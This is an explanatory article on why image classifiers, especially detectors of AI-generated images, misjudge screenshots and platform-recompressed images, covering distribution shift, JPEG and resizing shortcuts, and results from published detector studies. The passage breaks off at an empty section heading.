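# Why image classifiers trained on one dataset behave unpredictably on screenshots collected from the internet

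## Classifiers, decision boundaries and what makes screenshots different

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort images into AI-generated or not, hateful or harmless, or genuine login pages and phishing pages (copies built to steal passwords). Its developers train it on a source dataset, a set of correctly labelled images, and measure its accuracy with a held-out test on labelled images kept back from that dataset. Its users tend to apply it to different material, a target collection of unlabelled screenshots and other images gathered from social media, forums and websites.

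Classifiers that score well on their test set often do worse on images collected elsewhere. Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, trained classifiers to detect misinformation in Indian political WhatsApp groups, where doctored screenshots circulated alongside memes and old photographs. Their best classifiers of image content reached an accuracy of about 0.95 against randomly drawn images, but on images from other time periods accuracy fell as low as 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Classifiers that used only information about how an image spread, such as who had shared it and in which groups, stayed about as accurate, so the problem was in the images.

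### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, an image is a list x of 150,528 numbers. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass this list through many layers of arithmetic and end up with a much shorter list f(x), the features. Each feature responds to some pattern in the image. It might be an edge, a texture or the shape of a letter, and quite often it is a mixture that nobody has a name for. The last layer boils the features down to one number, the score:

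z = w · f(x) + b

Here w is a list of weights, one per feature, and the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results"; b is a constant. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the score z into a probability between 0 and 1, with z = 0 giving one half. The classifier assigns the image to the positive class (the class it is looking for) if z is above a threshold t. Setting t = 0 flags every image with a probability above one half, and a user who wants fewer flags can raise t.

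Some classifiers have two output units instead of one. The network in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) has one unit for the probability that an image is a screenshot from one of five social networks and another for the probability that it is a random image. The two probabilities sum to one, so the calculation is equivalent, with the difference between the two units' raw values used as z.

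The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. It is flat in feature space, where an image's distance from it is |z − t| / ‖w‖, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the 150,528-dimensional space of raw pixels, the boundary is a folded surface.

An example with two features shows how a screenshot can cross the decision boundary. Let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and t = 0. An image with features (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and a probability of 0.57, so the classifier flags it. Suppose a screenshot of the image has features (0.5, 0.6), although a person would see the same picture. Its score is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1 and its probability is 0.48, so the classifier doesn't flag it. In general, the score changes by w · (f(x′) − f(x)), where x′ is the altered image. An obvious visual change can therefore leave the score the same if it moves the features perpendicular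 to w, while an invisible change can flip the classification if it moves them along w and the image was already near the boundary.

Training adjusts w, b and the parameters of f so that the probabilities fit the labels in the source dataset. The labels constrain the decision boundary only in regions that contain source images, but the boundary also extends through regions that contain none. Training also rewards shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the source dataset but have no necessary connection with the class. If most of the hateful memes in a source dataset used the same white block lettering, a classifier could score well by detecting the lettering.

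### Counting the mistakes

A real example supplies the vocabulary for errors. Prasse, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *From Codebooks to VLMs*, tested whether vision-language models, which take an image with a written instruction and answer in words, can sort climate-change images from X by type. The best of them was Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. For the category "screenshot" they report the model's recall (0.88), its precision (0.71) and the number of images in the category, and from these one can work out the whole table of right and wrong answers, give or take some rounding:

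| | Model's answer: screenshot | Model's answer: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 2,171 | 296 | 2,467 |
| Not a screenshot | 887 | 32,516 | 33,403 |
| Total | 3,058 | 32,812 | 35,870 |

- Recall is the share of positive images that the classifier flags: 2,171 of 2,467, or 88%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative images that it wrongly flags: 887 of 33,403, or 2.7%.
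- Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly positive: 2,171 of 3,058, or 71%.
- The base rate is the share of the collection that belongs to the positive class: 2,467 of 35,870, or 6.9%.

Nearly three in ten of the images the model flags as screenshots are not screenshots, even though its false positive rate is under 3%. This is because precision depends on the base rate, and non-screenshots outnumber screenshots by more than thirteen to one. Accuracy is even less informative here. The model classifies 96.7% of these images correctly, but a program that never answered "screenshot" would get 93.1% right.

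For a classifier that outputs a numerical score, recall and the false positive rate depend on the threshold the user sets, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers but somewhat misleading for predicting what one will do. If every score in the target collection were two points lower than it would have been in the source dataset, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but recall at the old threshold could fall sharply.

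The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own prediction, which is p if it predicts "positive" and 1 − p if it predicts "negative". Calibration measures how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the images where its confidence is 0.9. A classifier that is well calibrated on one collection of images may not be on a new one.

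### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write y for the correct label of an image x. The joint distribution p(x, y) says how often each combination of image and label turns up in a collection, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution p(x, y) of images x and labels y can be factored in two ways. The first, p(x)p(y | x), corresponds to drawing an image and then its label, and the second, p(y)p(x | y), to drawing a label and then an image from that class. Distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between the source dataset and the target collection, and its main kinds are named according to which factor has changed.

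Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose a detector of AI-generated images is trained on files straight from cameras and image generators, then run on screenshots of posts that contain such pictures. If the class means "contains an AI-generated picture", the correct labelling rule stays the same, because taking a screenshot doesn't change whether the picture in the post is AI-generated. The detector can still perform worse on the screenshots, because it learned only an approximation of that rule, and learned it from different images.

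Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. The dataset for the screenshot classifier in *On the Origins of Memes* contained 28,821 screenshots and 10,630 other images, so 73% of it was screenshots, compared with 6.9% of the climate images above. If screenshots looked alike in both collections, and so did non-screenshots, an image with a 0.9 probability of being a screenshot in the first collection would have a probability of only about 0.2 in the second, because the prior odds fall from 2.7 to 0.07. Garimella and Eckles introduced a similar mismatch by synthesising extra examples of the rarer class to balance their data, while misinformation made up about 13% of the images shared in the groups.

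Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the correct label for the same image changes. This can happen with the class "screenshot" because datasets define it differently. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, a survey of the images in fact-checked misinformation, count an image as a screenshot only if it contains unmistakable interface elements such as buttons or menus. Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Donate or Create?*, count any image of the author's computer or phone screen. If a screenshot is cropped to show only a photograph it contains, the two definitions give the same pixels opposite labels. People also disagree when they apply the same written definitions. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, use a scheme of 20 image types, and an image can have more than one. Two experts who applied it chose exactly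 the same set of labels for 37% of images and at least one label in common for 92%.

Misinformation is harder to label because the label may depend on things outside the image. In July 2024, a fake post in the name of Southwest Airlines went viral during a global computer outage. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026) point out in *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* that readers who knew the background could recognise it as satire, while others might take it for a real announcement. The same screenshot could therefore be included in both a dataset of satire and a dataset of misinformation.

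Real collections mix all of this. Between two periods in the WhatsApp data, there was a terrorist attack in Kashmir, a military stand-off with Pakistan and a national election. The subjects of the images changed, the volume of misinformation rose sharply, and a genuine old photograph could become misinformation overnight when someone gave it a new caption. We can't tell from the published figures how much each change contributed to the fall from 0.95 to 0.55.

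It also matters whether a researcher can reproduce a shift in the laboratory. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, for instance by adding noise or compressing them, and natural if it comes from unmodified images collected in a different way. They tested 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled photographs, on ImageNetV2, a second test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected earlier to replicate the original. Every classifier scored lower on the replica. Screenshots bring both kinds of shift, because the file has been processed several times and the content also differs from the training images.

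### How a screenshot comes about

A screenshot is an image that software saves from what a screen displays. People post screenshots for reasons that affect what ends up in the picture, and Zaki and colleagues list several. Facebook shows only a bare preview of a link to a tweet, so people post a picture of the tweet instead. A screenshot also preserves a post that its author might delete, and it lets people comment on several posts at once, or on one post without giving it any engagement. The original picture can go through about eight steps before it reaches the classifier, though not all of them happen every time.

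| Step | Effect on pixels | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering on the screen | Draws text and interface; rescales any photograph to fit the layout | Adds names, buttons, counters and captions around the picture |
| Capture | Copies the display at the device's resolution | Picks up whatever else is showing, such as a clock or a notification |
| Cropping | Discards some pixels and leaves the others alone | Removes context, sometimes the whole interface |
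| Annotating or stitching | Overwrites some pixels or joins several images | Adds arrows, circles, comments or further posts |
| Saving, often as PNG | None, if the format is lossless | None |
| Recompression by a platform | Alters values across the image, usually by a little | Normally none that a person would notice |
| Reposting and capturing again | Repeats the steps above | Wraps the image in another interface |
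| Resizing to the classifier's input | Recomputes every pixel | Can make small text unreadable |

Screenshots differ from photographs partly because software draws letters and buttons in flat colours with sharp edges and no camera sensor noise. A photograph inside a post has usually been through JPEG compression once, and the browser or app decodes and rescales it before the screenshot is taken. A PNG screenshot therefore preserves the photograph only as displayed, including the damage from compression and rescaling, and it drops the original file's record of how it was made. Dufour and colleagues note that capture can recompress or resize the underlying picture, and that this is known to weaken forensic methods that look for traces of compression.

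The image then goes back into circulation. Platforms commonly re-encode uploads, often as JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space. Forensic researchers took an early interest in this processing. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) uses a dataset of 2,720 JPEG images collected through services such as Twitter, Tumblr, WhatsApp and Telegram. People also screenshot posts and share them again. Zaki and colleagues show a Facebook post containing a screenshot of an Instagram post, which itself contains a screenshot of a tweet. The tweet's text is now surrounded by two more interfaces and has probably been rescaled at each stage. Other people stitch several tweets into one tall image, or circle a word in yellow.

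Web tools such as TweetGen produce images that look like screenshots of social media posts, but nobody wrote the posts. According to *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* (2024), these images are indistinguishable from screenshots of real posts. If that is right, no amount of training would let a classifier tell the two apart from pixels alone.

The classifier's own software performs the last step in the table, resizing the image. A phone screenshot might be 1,170 pixels wide and 2,532 high, with letters 40 pixels tall. Bagdon and colleagues resized images to 224 by 224 pixels for the image-only model they trained, which would shrink those letters to less than 4 pixels tall and squash them to under half their proper height relative to their width. Prasse and colleagues limited images to 512 by 512 pixels and kept the proportions, which would leave the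 letters about 8 pixels tall. The choice might hardly matter for a landscape photograph, but it can determine whether any words on a page of text are still readable in the image the classifier receives.

Photographing a screen differs from taking a screenshot. The camera adds its own noise, lens blur and viewing angle, often with glare or a ripple pattern from the screen's pixel grid. Because the result is a genuine photograph, the file has the consistent marks of one. Dufour and colleagues label such pictures "Analog Gap" images. These always made up less than 5% of the misinformation images they studied, and their share declined steadily, perhaps because more people now know how to take a screenshot. One of their examples combines both types in a screenshot of a Facebook post that contains a photograph of a screen.

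### How common screenshots are

Estimates of the share of screenshots among the images people post depend heavily on the sample. The 6.9% from Prasse and colleagues is probably the most usable. It refers to images in posts on X from 2019 to 2022 that mentioned climate change, and single photographs made up 66% of the same set. The screenshot category included images of plain text, which raises the figure. Most of the images came from the centres of clusters of similar images, which makes the sample more varied but less representative of what people post. Human reviewers checked the automatic labels of 50,000 images, and the set contains only the 35,870 (about 72%) whose labels they accepted. The share would be off if they rejected some types of image more often than others.

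Dufour and colleagues found that screenshots were common enough in misinformation to track separately, and that many of them showed social media posts. They regard their estimates as almost certainly too low because of their strict rule about visible interface elements. Borenstein and colleagues divided screenshots into social media, news and other, and applied these categories to 26,979 posts that X users had corrected. They found that news screenshots are over-represented in misinformation about vaccination. The share of screenshots evidently varies with the topic, so a figure from climate posts may be a poor guide to a collection about vaccines.

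Screenshots from people's phones would be different again. Zaki and colleagues cite a study by Mottelson in which fewer than 40% of smartphone screenshots came from social media apps.

The way researchers build a source dataset can leave it without any screenshots. Bagdon and colleagues collected 2,507 posts from 522 people in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Some participants provided real posts from their own accounts, and others wrote new ones for the study and chose a picture from a Flickr database. The real posts contained more screenshots and memes, while the invented ones contained more professional photographs. Text appeared in 43% of the images in the invented posts and in 58% of those in participants' most recent real posts. Participants complained that the database was limiting because someone who wanted to react to a particular news item could not show it.

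## How compression, file format and resizing move images across the boundary

A classifier can give different answers for two copies of a picture that look identical to a person if a platform has compressed only one of them. Most of the evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images, which are unusually sensitive to file handling. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring point out in *BIAS-ID* (2026) that a good object classifier recognises a cow in a compressed photograph because the cow is still visible. A generated image may contain nothing visibly wrong, so a detector has to rely on faint traces that a camera or generator left in the pixels, which ordinary file handling alters. A classifier of hateful memes is probably less affected because it responds to words and faces.

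### What JPEG compression removes and adds

A JPEG encoder cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies by the same step size. Fine patterns generally get larger steps because people barely notice errors in them. All the steps grow as the quality setting (from 1 to 100) goes down.

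In JPEG's standard table for brightness, the rounding step for the finest pattern is 10 at quality 95 and 20 at quality 90. If that pattern has a coefficient of 8, it becomes 10 at quality 95, because 8/10 rounds to 1, but disappears at quality 90, because 8/20 rounds to 0.

JPEG compression removes fine detail, including any traces the image generator left there. *CO-SPY* (2025) compares the average frequency content of 500 real and 500 generated images. The generated images had abnormal patterns at high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail, but JPEG compression considerably reduced the difference. Compression also adds traces, because it rounds the frequency coefficients to multiples of fixed step sizes and leaves neighbouring blocks slightly mismatched at their edges. The loss of detail makes real and generated images harder for any detector to tell apart, while the added traces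 do harm mainly when a detector has learned to associate them with one class.

### How a detector learns the file format

GenImage, a widely used dataset from 2023, combines photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight image generators. The photographs are JPEGs, most of them at quality 96, while the generated images are PNGs that have never undergone lossy compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found much the same split in five other datasets. A detector of generated images can classify many of these images correctly just by responding to compression traces, which remain in the pixels after decoding.

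Suppose one feature in the score formula measures the strength of compression traces. Images with strong traces are nearly always labelled "real" in this source dataset, so training gives the feature a negative weight, say −3. If recompression raises the feature by 0.5, the score drops by 1.5 whether the picture is real or generated. A generated image with a score of 1 would drop to −0.5, and the classifier's estimated probability that it is generated would fall from 0.73 to 0.38.

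Grommelt and colleagues tested whether actual detectors behave this way. They trained ResNet50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images. Accuracy fell steeply even at quality 95, because the detectors began to classify generated images as real. Compression might simply have erased the generators' traces, so the researchers also tested real photographs of faces stored as PNGs, which have no such traces to lose. One detector, trained on Midjourney images, correctly classified 80.45% of these faces before compression, 94.84% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60, so compressing the photographs eliminated its false positives.

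The same mismatch undermined the published results of a detection method called DIRE. DIRE uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to turn an image into noise and back. It subtracts the result from the original, and a classifier sorts these difference images into real and generated. In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) noticed that the difference images for real photographs were JPEGs at quality 95, while those for generated images were PNGs. They suspected that the software had reused each original's file extension. The classifiers were 99.6% to 100% accurate on the published files. When the researchers saved the generated images' differences as JPEGs too, changing nothing else, accuracy fell to about 50%, with practically everything classified as real.

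They also ran a test with no real images. They took 1,000 difference images from one generator, labelled half of them "real" and converted that half to JPEG. The classifiers separated the two halves with at least 99.7% accuracy.

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker and colleagues deliberately produced the shortcut in both directions. They trained three versions of a classifier on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX, varying only the compression. They then measured how much JPEG compression changed the predicted probability that a new image was generated, averaged over a range of quality levels.

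| Training files | Mean change for real images | Mean change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random JPEG compression of both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Real images at JPEG quality 80, generated images uncompressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Real images uncompressed, generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The table shows the difference between a lack of robustness and a bias towards one class, which accuracy figures tend to hide. If p(x) is the detector's probability that image x is generated, then a transformation T shifts it by p(T(x)) − p(x). When compression only destroys evidence, real images shift up towards 0.5 and generated ones shift down towards it, so the two mean shifts roughly cancel. Ricker and colleagues call this a lack of robustness. If the shifts don't cancel, the detector has a bias towards one class. More training on compressed images might reduce a bias, but it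 can't restore detail that compression has deleted.

Grommelt and colleagues retrained their detectors with every image, real or generated, compressed at JPEG quality 96. Average accuracy on test images at quality 95 rose from 53.91% to 67.17%, so much of the earlier failure must have come from detectors using compression differences to tell real images from generated ones. At quality 60, accuracy rose only from 50.58% to 55.07%, so the detectors were still close to guessing on more heavily compressed images.

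### Image size as a shortcut

The real and generated images in GenImage also differ in size. Each generator produces one fixed size, from 128 by 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1,024 by 1,024 for Midjourney, while ImageNet photographs vary and are mostly around 450 by 450. ResNet50 takes inputs of 224 by 224, so a typical photograph shrinks by half, while a 256-pixel image from the generator GLIDE shrinks only slightly. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels and leaves traces that depend on how far the image shrank, so the network can detect the original size even though all its inputs are the same size.

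The detectors that Grommelt and colleagues trained did worst on real photographs about the same size as the generated images in the training data. The BigGAN detector, for example, classified most photographs correctly but was less accurate on small ones with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

To remove both mismatches, the researchers kept only photographs at JPEG quality 96 with sides of 450 to 550 pixels, and used generators that output 512-by-512 images. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all the generators in GenImage rose by 11.06 points for ResNet50, from 71.68% to 82.74%, and by 11.74 points for Swin-T, a newer type of network. Part of the gain depends on also converting PNG test images to JPEG at quality 96 before classifying them. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, another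 512-pixel generator, so the shared size had probably inflated the original figure.

### A real photograph saved as a PNG screenshot

Grommelt and colleagues didn't test screenshots, so what follows is an inference. When a real photograph in a social media post is rescaled for display, its 8-by-8 JPEG blocks are blurred and their spacing changes. Saving a screenshot of the post as a PNG adds no new compression traces. A detector with the GenImage shortcut should therefore give the screenshot a higher "generated" score than the original file, and some real photographs would cross the decision boundary and become false positives.

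The face photographs in the experiment are a fairly close parallel. They came from Flickr, so many had probably been JPEGs before the dataset's makers cropped, rescaled and saved them as PNGs. The detector wrongly flagged almost a fifth of the face photographs.

If someone posts the screenshot and the platform converts it to JPEG, the score should move back down. The classifier would then mistake fewer real photographs for generated ones, but it would also miss more generated pictures. The classification might therefore depend on whether a researcher collected the screenshot before or after it was uploaded. The size of this effect is hard to guess. A photograph displayed at exactly its original size would keep its block pattern in the screenshot, and its score might hardly change.

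### Resizing matters even without a source dataset

Some detectors are not trained on real and generated images. They compute a score with a network built for another purpose and compare it with a threshold, so they might be expected to avoid dataset shortcuts. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited two such detectors on 1,500 images from GenImage: 800 photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators.

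One detector follows the AEROBLADE method, which passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to compress it into a compact code and rebuild it. The autoencoder tends to rebuild generated images with smaller errors, so a small error counts as evidence of generation. Zhou and Wang prepared the images in two ways, either scaling the shorter side to 512 pixels and then cropping, or cropping up to 512 pixels from the centre without scaling. The table gives the AUC for each method of preparation, along with the generators' output sizes as Grommelt and colleagues list them.

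| Generator | Output size (pixels) | AUC, scaled to 512 | AUC, cropped without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 | 0.911 | 0.528 |
| ADM | 256 | 0.772 | 0.697 |
| GLIDE | 256 | 0.983 | 0.922 |
| VQDM | 256 | 0.649 | 0.664 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| Wukong | 512 | 0.822 | 0.853 |
| Midjourney | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.989 |

Scaling the images or leaving them unscaled changes the detector's score on BigGAN by 0.38, from excellent to barely above chance, and changes its score on Midjourney by 0.155 in the opposite direction. Scaling mostly helps with small generated images and hurts with large ones. It probably helps with small images because enlarging a 128-pixel image fourfold makes it very smooth, and smooth images are easy to rebuild. If so, the detector is partly responding to enlargement, and a small real photograph stretched by a web page would also look suspicious.

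The other detector, modelled on RIGID, adds a little random noise to an image and measures how much the image's features change in a pretrained network, assuming that real images change less. At a noise level of 0.05 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), the AUC was 0.931 for BigGAN but 0.408 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.445 for Wukong, both worse than chance. With only 100 generated images per generator, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the Wukong result would be weak evidence by itself. But Wukong's AUC fell to 0.169 at a noise level of 0.3, and all seven generators were above 0.5 at 0.01. The test images were the same throughout, so changing the noise level was enough to reverse how the detector ranked real and generated images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong.

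Zhou and Wang also found an odd case where compression seemed to help. The AUC of one version of the AEROBLADE-style detector rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 at JPEG quality 50. The photographs had already been JPEG-compressed and the generated images had not, so the same treatment affected the two classes differently. When the researchers first re-encoded every image at quality 95, the gain halved, and nearly all of what remained came from BigGAN. Accounting for format changed the AUC on otherwise unprocessed images by only about 0.01, much less than for the trained detectors. The audit covers older generators and no social media processing, so its absolute figures shouldn't be applied to a collection of screenshots.

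### What three platforms do to the same files

In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to each of Facebook, X and Telegram, then downloaded the results. X compressed images at JPEG quality 87 and Telegram at 85, while Facebook varied the quality between 61 and 92 depending on the image. Facebook also reduced images to a width of 720 pixels, X to a width of 1,200 and Telegram to a height of 800. By these rules, a phone screenshot of 1,170 by 2,532 pixels would keep its size on X but shrink to about 720 by 1,558 on Facebook and 370 by 800 on Telegram. Letters 40 pixels tall would be about 13 pixels tall on Telegram. Platforms change such rules often, so these figures may already be out of date.

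The researchers trained six detectors on unshared files and tested them on the shared copies. One detector, NPR, looks for relationships between neighbouring pixels that generators create when they enlarge an image internally. It detected 100% of the unshared faces generated by StyleGAN2, but 0% after they were shared on Facebook, 1% after Telegram and 4% after X. It classified almost all the real photographs correctly throughout, but on the shared copies it labelled nearly every image real, so that accuracy is weak evidence that it could tell real from generated.

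X served as a control because it left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels untouched, including everything from Stable Diffusion 1.5. NPR's recall on those images was 43% both before sharing and after sharing on X, but 8% after Facebook and 6% after Telegram. The pictures were of the same kind in each case, so Facebook's and Telegram's processing must account for the losses.

Another detector, MISLNet, shifted in the opposite direction, labelling more faces as fake after Facebook processed them. Its false positive rate on real faces rose from 1% to 59%, and its recall on StyleGAN3 faces rose from 0% to 78%. In a test using only generated faces, it would have seemed to improve. CLIP-D was the most stable of the six detectors. It adds a simple classifier to CLIP, a large network that links images with text, and its developers had included JPEG compression in its training. It still lost up to 16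 points on some classes of image after Facebook's processing.

The six detectors in *BIAS-ID* also responded differently to image processing. Stronger JPEG compression pushed the scores of AIDE and SPAI towards "real", while WebP, another compressed format common on websites, pushed DRCT towards "generated". Enlarging images raised the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI. B-Free, whose developers had matched the content and processing of real and generated training images, stayed stable under light and moderate JPEG compression. All six showed bias under at least one transformation.

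### Repeated sharing and re-digitization

An image that spreads widely is usually uploaded more than once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. They built RRDataset, which contains 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images of everyday life and of subjects such as wars, disasters and politics. They then shared every image in two to six rounds on services including WhatsApp, WeChat, Facebook, X and Telegram.

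Each image also has a re-digitized copy, made by scanning a colour print or by photographing a print, a screen or a projection. Each copy keeps the original's label, so a photograph of a generated picture still counts as generated.

Li and colleagues tested 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models. They first trained almost all of the detectors on part of GenImage, then adjusted them on a subset of RRDataset. They gave the vision-language models no further training. Each cell below gives recall on generated images, then the false positive rate on real ones, both in per cent.

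| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After re-digitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.52 / 4.48 | 92.82 / 4.91 | 64.34 / 3.78 |
| DIRE | 89.72 / 1.75 | 90.34 / 2.13 | 1.42 / 1.11 |
| SAFE | 98.29 / 11.78 | 0.88 / 1.15 | 2.29 / 1.18 |
| AIDE | 78.95 / 21.06 | 74.72 / 21.25 | 76.04 / 16.87 |
| GPT-4o | 96.30 / 7.32 | 79.41 / 9.99 | 69.23 / 23.08 |

Of the 17 detectors, SAFE caught the most generated images in their original files, but its recall fell by 97.41 points after the images were shared. It then flagged about 1% of images in each class, so its answers no longer helped distinguish generated images from real ones. The figures don't show whether SAFE still scored generated images higher than real ones. If it did, a lower threshold could recover some of its performance, but no threshold would help if compression had destroyed all the traces it relies on.

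The retrained version of DIRE performed almost as well after images were shared on online platforms, but it missed nearly every generated image after re-digitization. DIRE's format flaw probably doesn't explain these results, because the real and generated images had gone through the same platforms and DIRE still told them apart. It may have failed after re-digitization because it detects traces of generation in fine detail, which a camera's noise and blur would cover.

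AIDE looks like the exception, since its recall stayed within about 4 points. Li and colleagues credit its use of CLIP features, which reflect the content of an image more than its fine detail. But AIDE was far less stable on GenImage, where Kang et al. (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images*, measured an accuracy of about 83% on rescaled images but only 57.22% at JPEG quality 90, a light compression. Its stability on RRDataset may be due in large part to its adjustment on images from that dataset. AIDE also started with a false positive rate of 21%, so it would be a poor choice for most collections even if it never got worse.

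Using content instead of pixel traces doesn't fully solve the problem, because vision-language models also get worse on altered images. GPT-4o was more accurate than 15 of the 17 specialised detectors on the original files, but its recall fell by 17 points after sharing and 27 after re-digitization, which also tripled its false positive rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined in a similar way. A few weaker models caught more generated images after re-digitization than before, though they still missed most of them. The vision-language models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested large pretrained image networks with a simple classifier on top, and the best reached about 72% accuracy on both the shared and the re-digitized images.

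People also found the processed images harder to judge. Li and colleagues showed 192 participants original, shared and re-digitized images, with one group seeing everyday scenes and the other seeing subjects such as war and disasters. In the everyday group, the share of generated images that participants identified fell from 65% for originals to 47% after sharing and 42% after re-digitization. In the other group, it fell from 46% for originals to 23% after sharing and 29% after re-digitization. Participants were also less certain about processed images. They felt somewhat or very certain about 52% of their answers for originals, 38% for shared images and 23% for re-digitized ones.

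Participants took a second test after studying two further examples. Recognition of generated images rose from 42% to 56% overall, and in the everyday group the losses from sharing almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute this to fast learning from examples. They describe no comparison group that repeated the test without the examples, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Longer chains and newer generators

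Most of the generators in these tests are now old. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) used 42 newer ones and put each test image through a chain of up to five processing steps, drawn from 35 operations at five strengths. On the hardest processed images, the best ready-made specialised detector reached an AUC of 0.550, and the best detector trained on the paper's own data reached 0.752. Some of the operations were deliberate attacks or invisible watermarks, so these figures probably overstate the damage from ordinary handling. But repeated recompression, which is ordinary, harmed detection even at its mildest setting.

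Vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 weren't much better. Their median AUC fell from 0.625 on unprocessed images to 0.538 on processed ones, where the best model, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, reached 0.622.

Processing sometimes also made detectors flag more real images as generated. Repeated compression mostly made specialised detectors miss more generated images, whereas neural compression, in which a trained network encodes the image, mostly made them flag more real ones. Gushchin and colleagues examined a vision-language model whose answers shifted towards "generated" under every group of operations. A user who knows only that a collection contains processed images therefore can't tell which kind of error will increase.

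### Tests on software screenshots

No published study of useful size seems to have captured real and generated images with screenshot software and compared a detector's scores before and after. RRDataset comes close, but its re-digitized copies come from a camera or scanner. TrueFake covers uploads and downloads. Gushchin and colleagues mention screenshots among the things that happen to images online, but they excluded collages and images dominated by text from their dataset, which would rule out many screenshots.

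Two datasets from June 2026 contain screenshots as a type of content, but neither isolates the effect of taking a screenshot. *TextFake* (2026) includes 8,002 screenshots among its 10,000 real images and re-encodes every image at JPEG quality 99 to remove differences in format. *TextRich* (2026) has a format mismatch, since all its generated images are PNGs and some of its real interface screenshots are JPEGs. The detector NPR did best of those tested on *TextRich*, but moderate lossy compression cut its recall to nearly zero in all six image categories. Blurring the images hardly affected its accuracy.

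The only direct test is a 24-image pilot in *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction* (2025). The detector's AUC fell from 0.833 on the original images to 0.767 after a "screenshot" operation, but stayed at 0.833 after JPEG compression at quality 60. All the pilot's AUC values are multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be if each came from only 30 pairings of a real image with a generated one. If so, the drop after the screenshot operation would amount to two pairings that changed order.

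## Text, page layouts and meanings that the training images lacked

A classifier can fail on a perfectly preserved screenshot if the screenshot shows something missing from the source dataset, such as a chat conversation, a redesigned logo or a joke about last week's news. Researchers have studied this most closely for memes, where the words often matter as much as the picture, and for phishing pages, where a detector compares a screenshot of the page with the logos and layouts of known brands.

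### Why unfamiliar images still get an answer

Training gives a network features that help separate the source images. If none of those images shows a chat conversation, nothing in training favors a feature for chat conversations. A chat screenshot still yields a full list of feature values, because its rounded boxes, blocks of text and small profile pictures partly match patterns from other images. The classifier's score therefore depends on which source images the screenshot happens to resemble.

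With two classes, the score has to fall on one side of the threshold or the other. A classifier with a longer list of classes computes a score z for each class and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The probabilities add up to one for every image. Suppose a classifier of login pages has three brands on its list and gives a genuine page from the first brand scores of 6, 4 and 3. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A page from a company that isn't on the list might match all three brands badly, with scores of −3, −5 and −6. It gets the same probabilities, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

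One remedy is to add an "other" class, but its training examples can cover only some of what lies outside the list. Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz (2019), in *VisualPhishNet*, argue that a phishing detector trained this way could fail on websites that were not among its examples. They also describe an older dataset in which the phishing pages were mostly bare login forms, while the genuine pages had much more content. A classifier could do well on that dataset by treating a login form as a sign of phishing, but it would then flag genuine login pages.

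### Facebook's constructed memes and Pinterest's real ones

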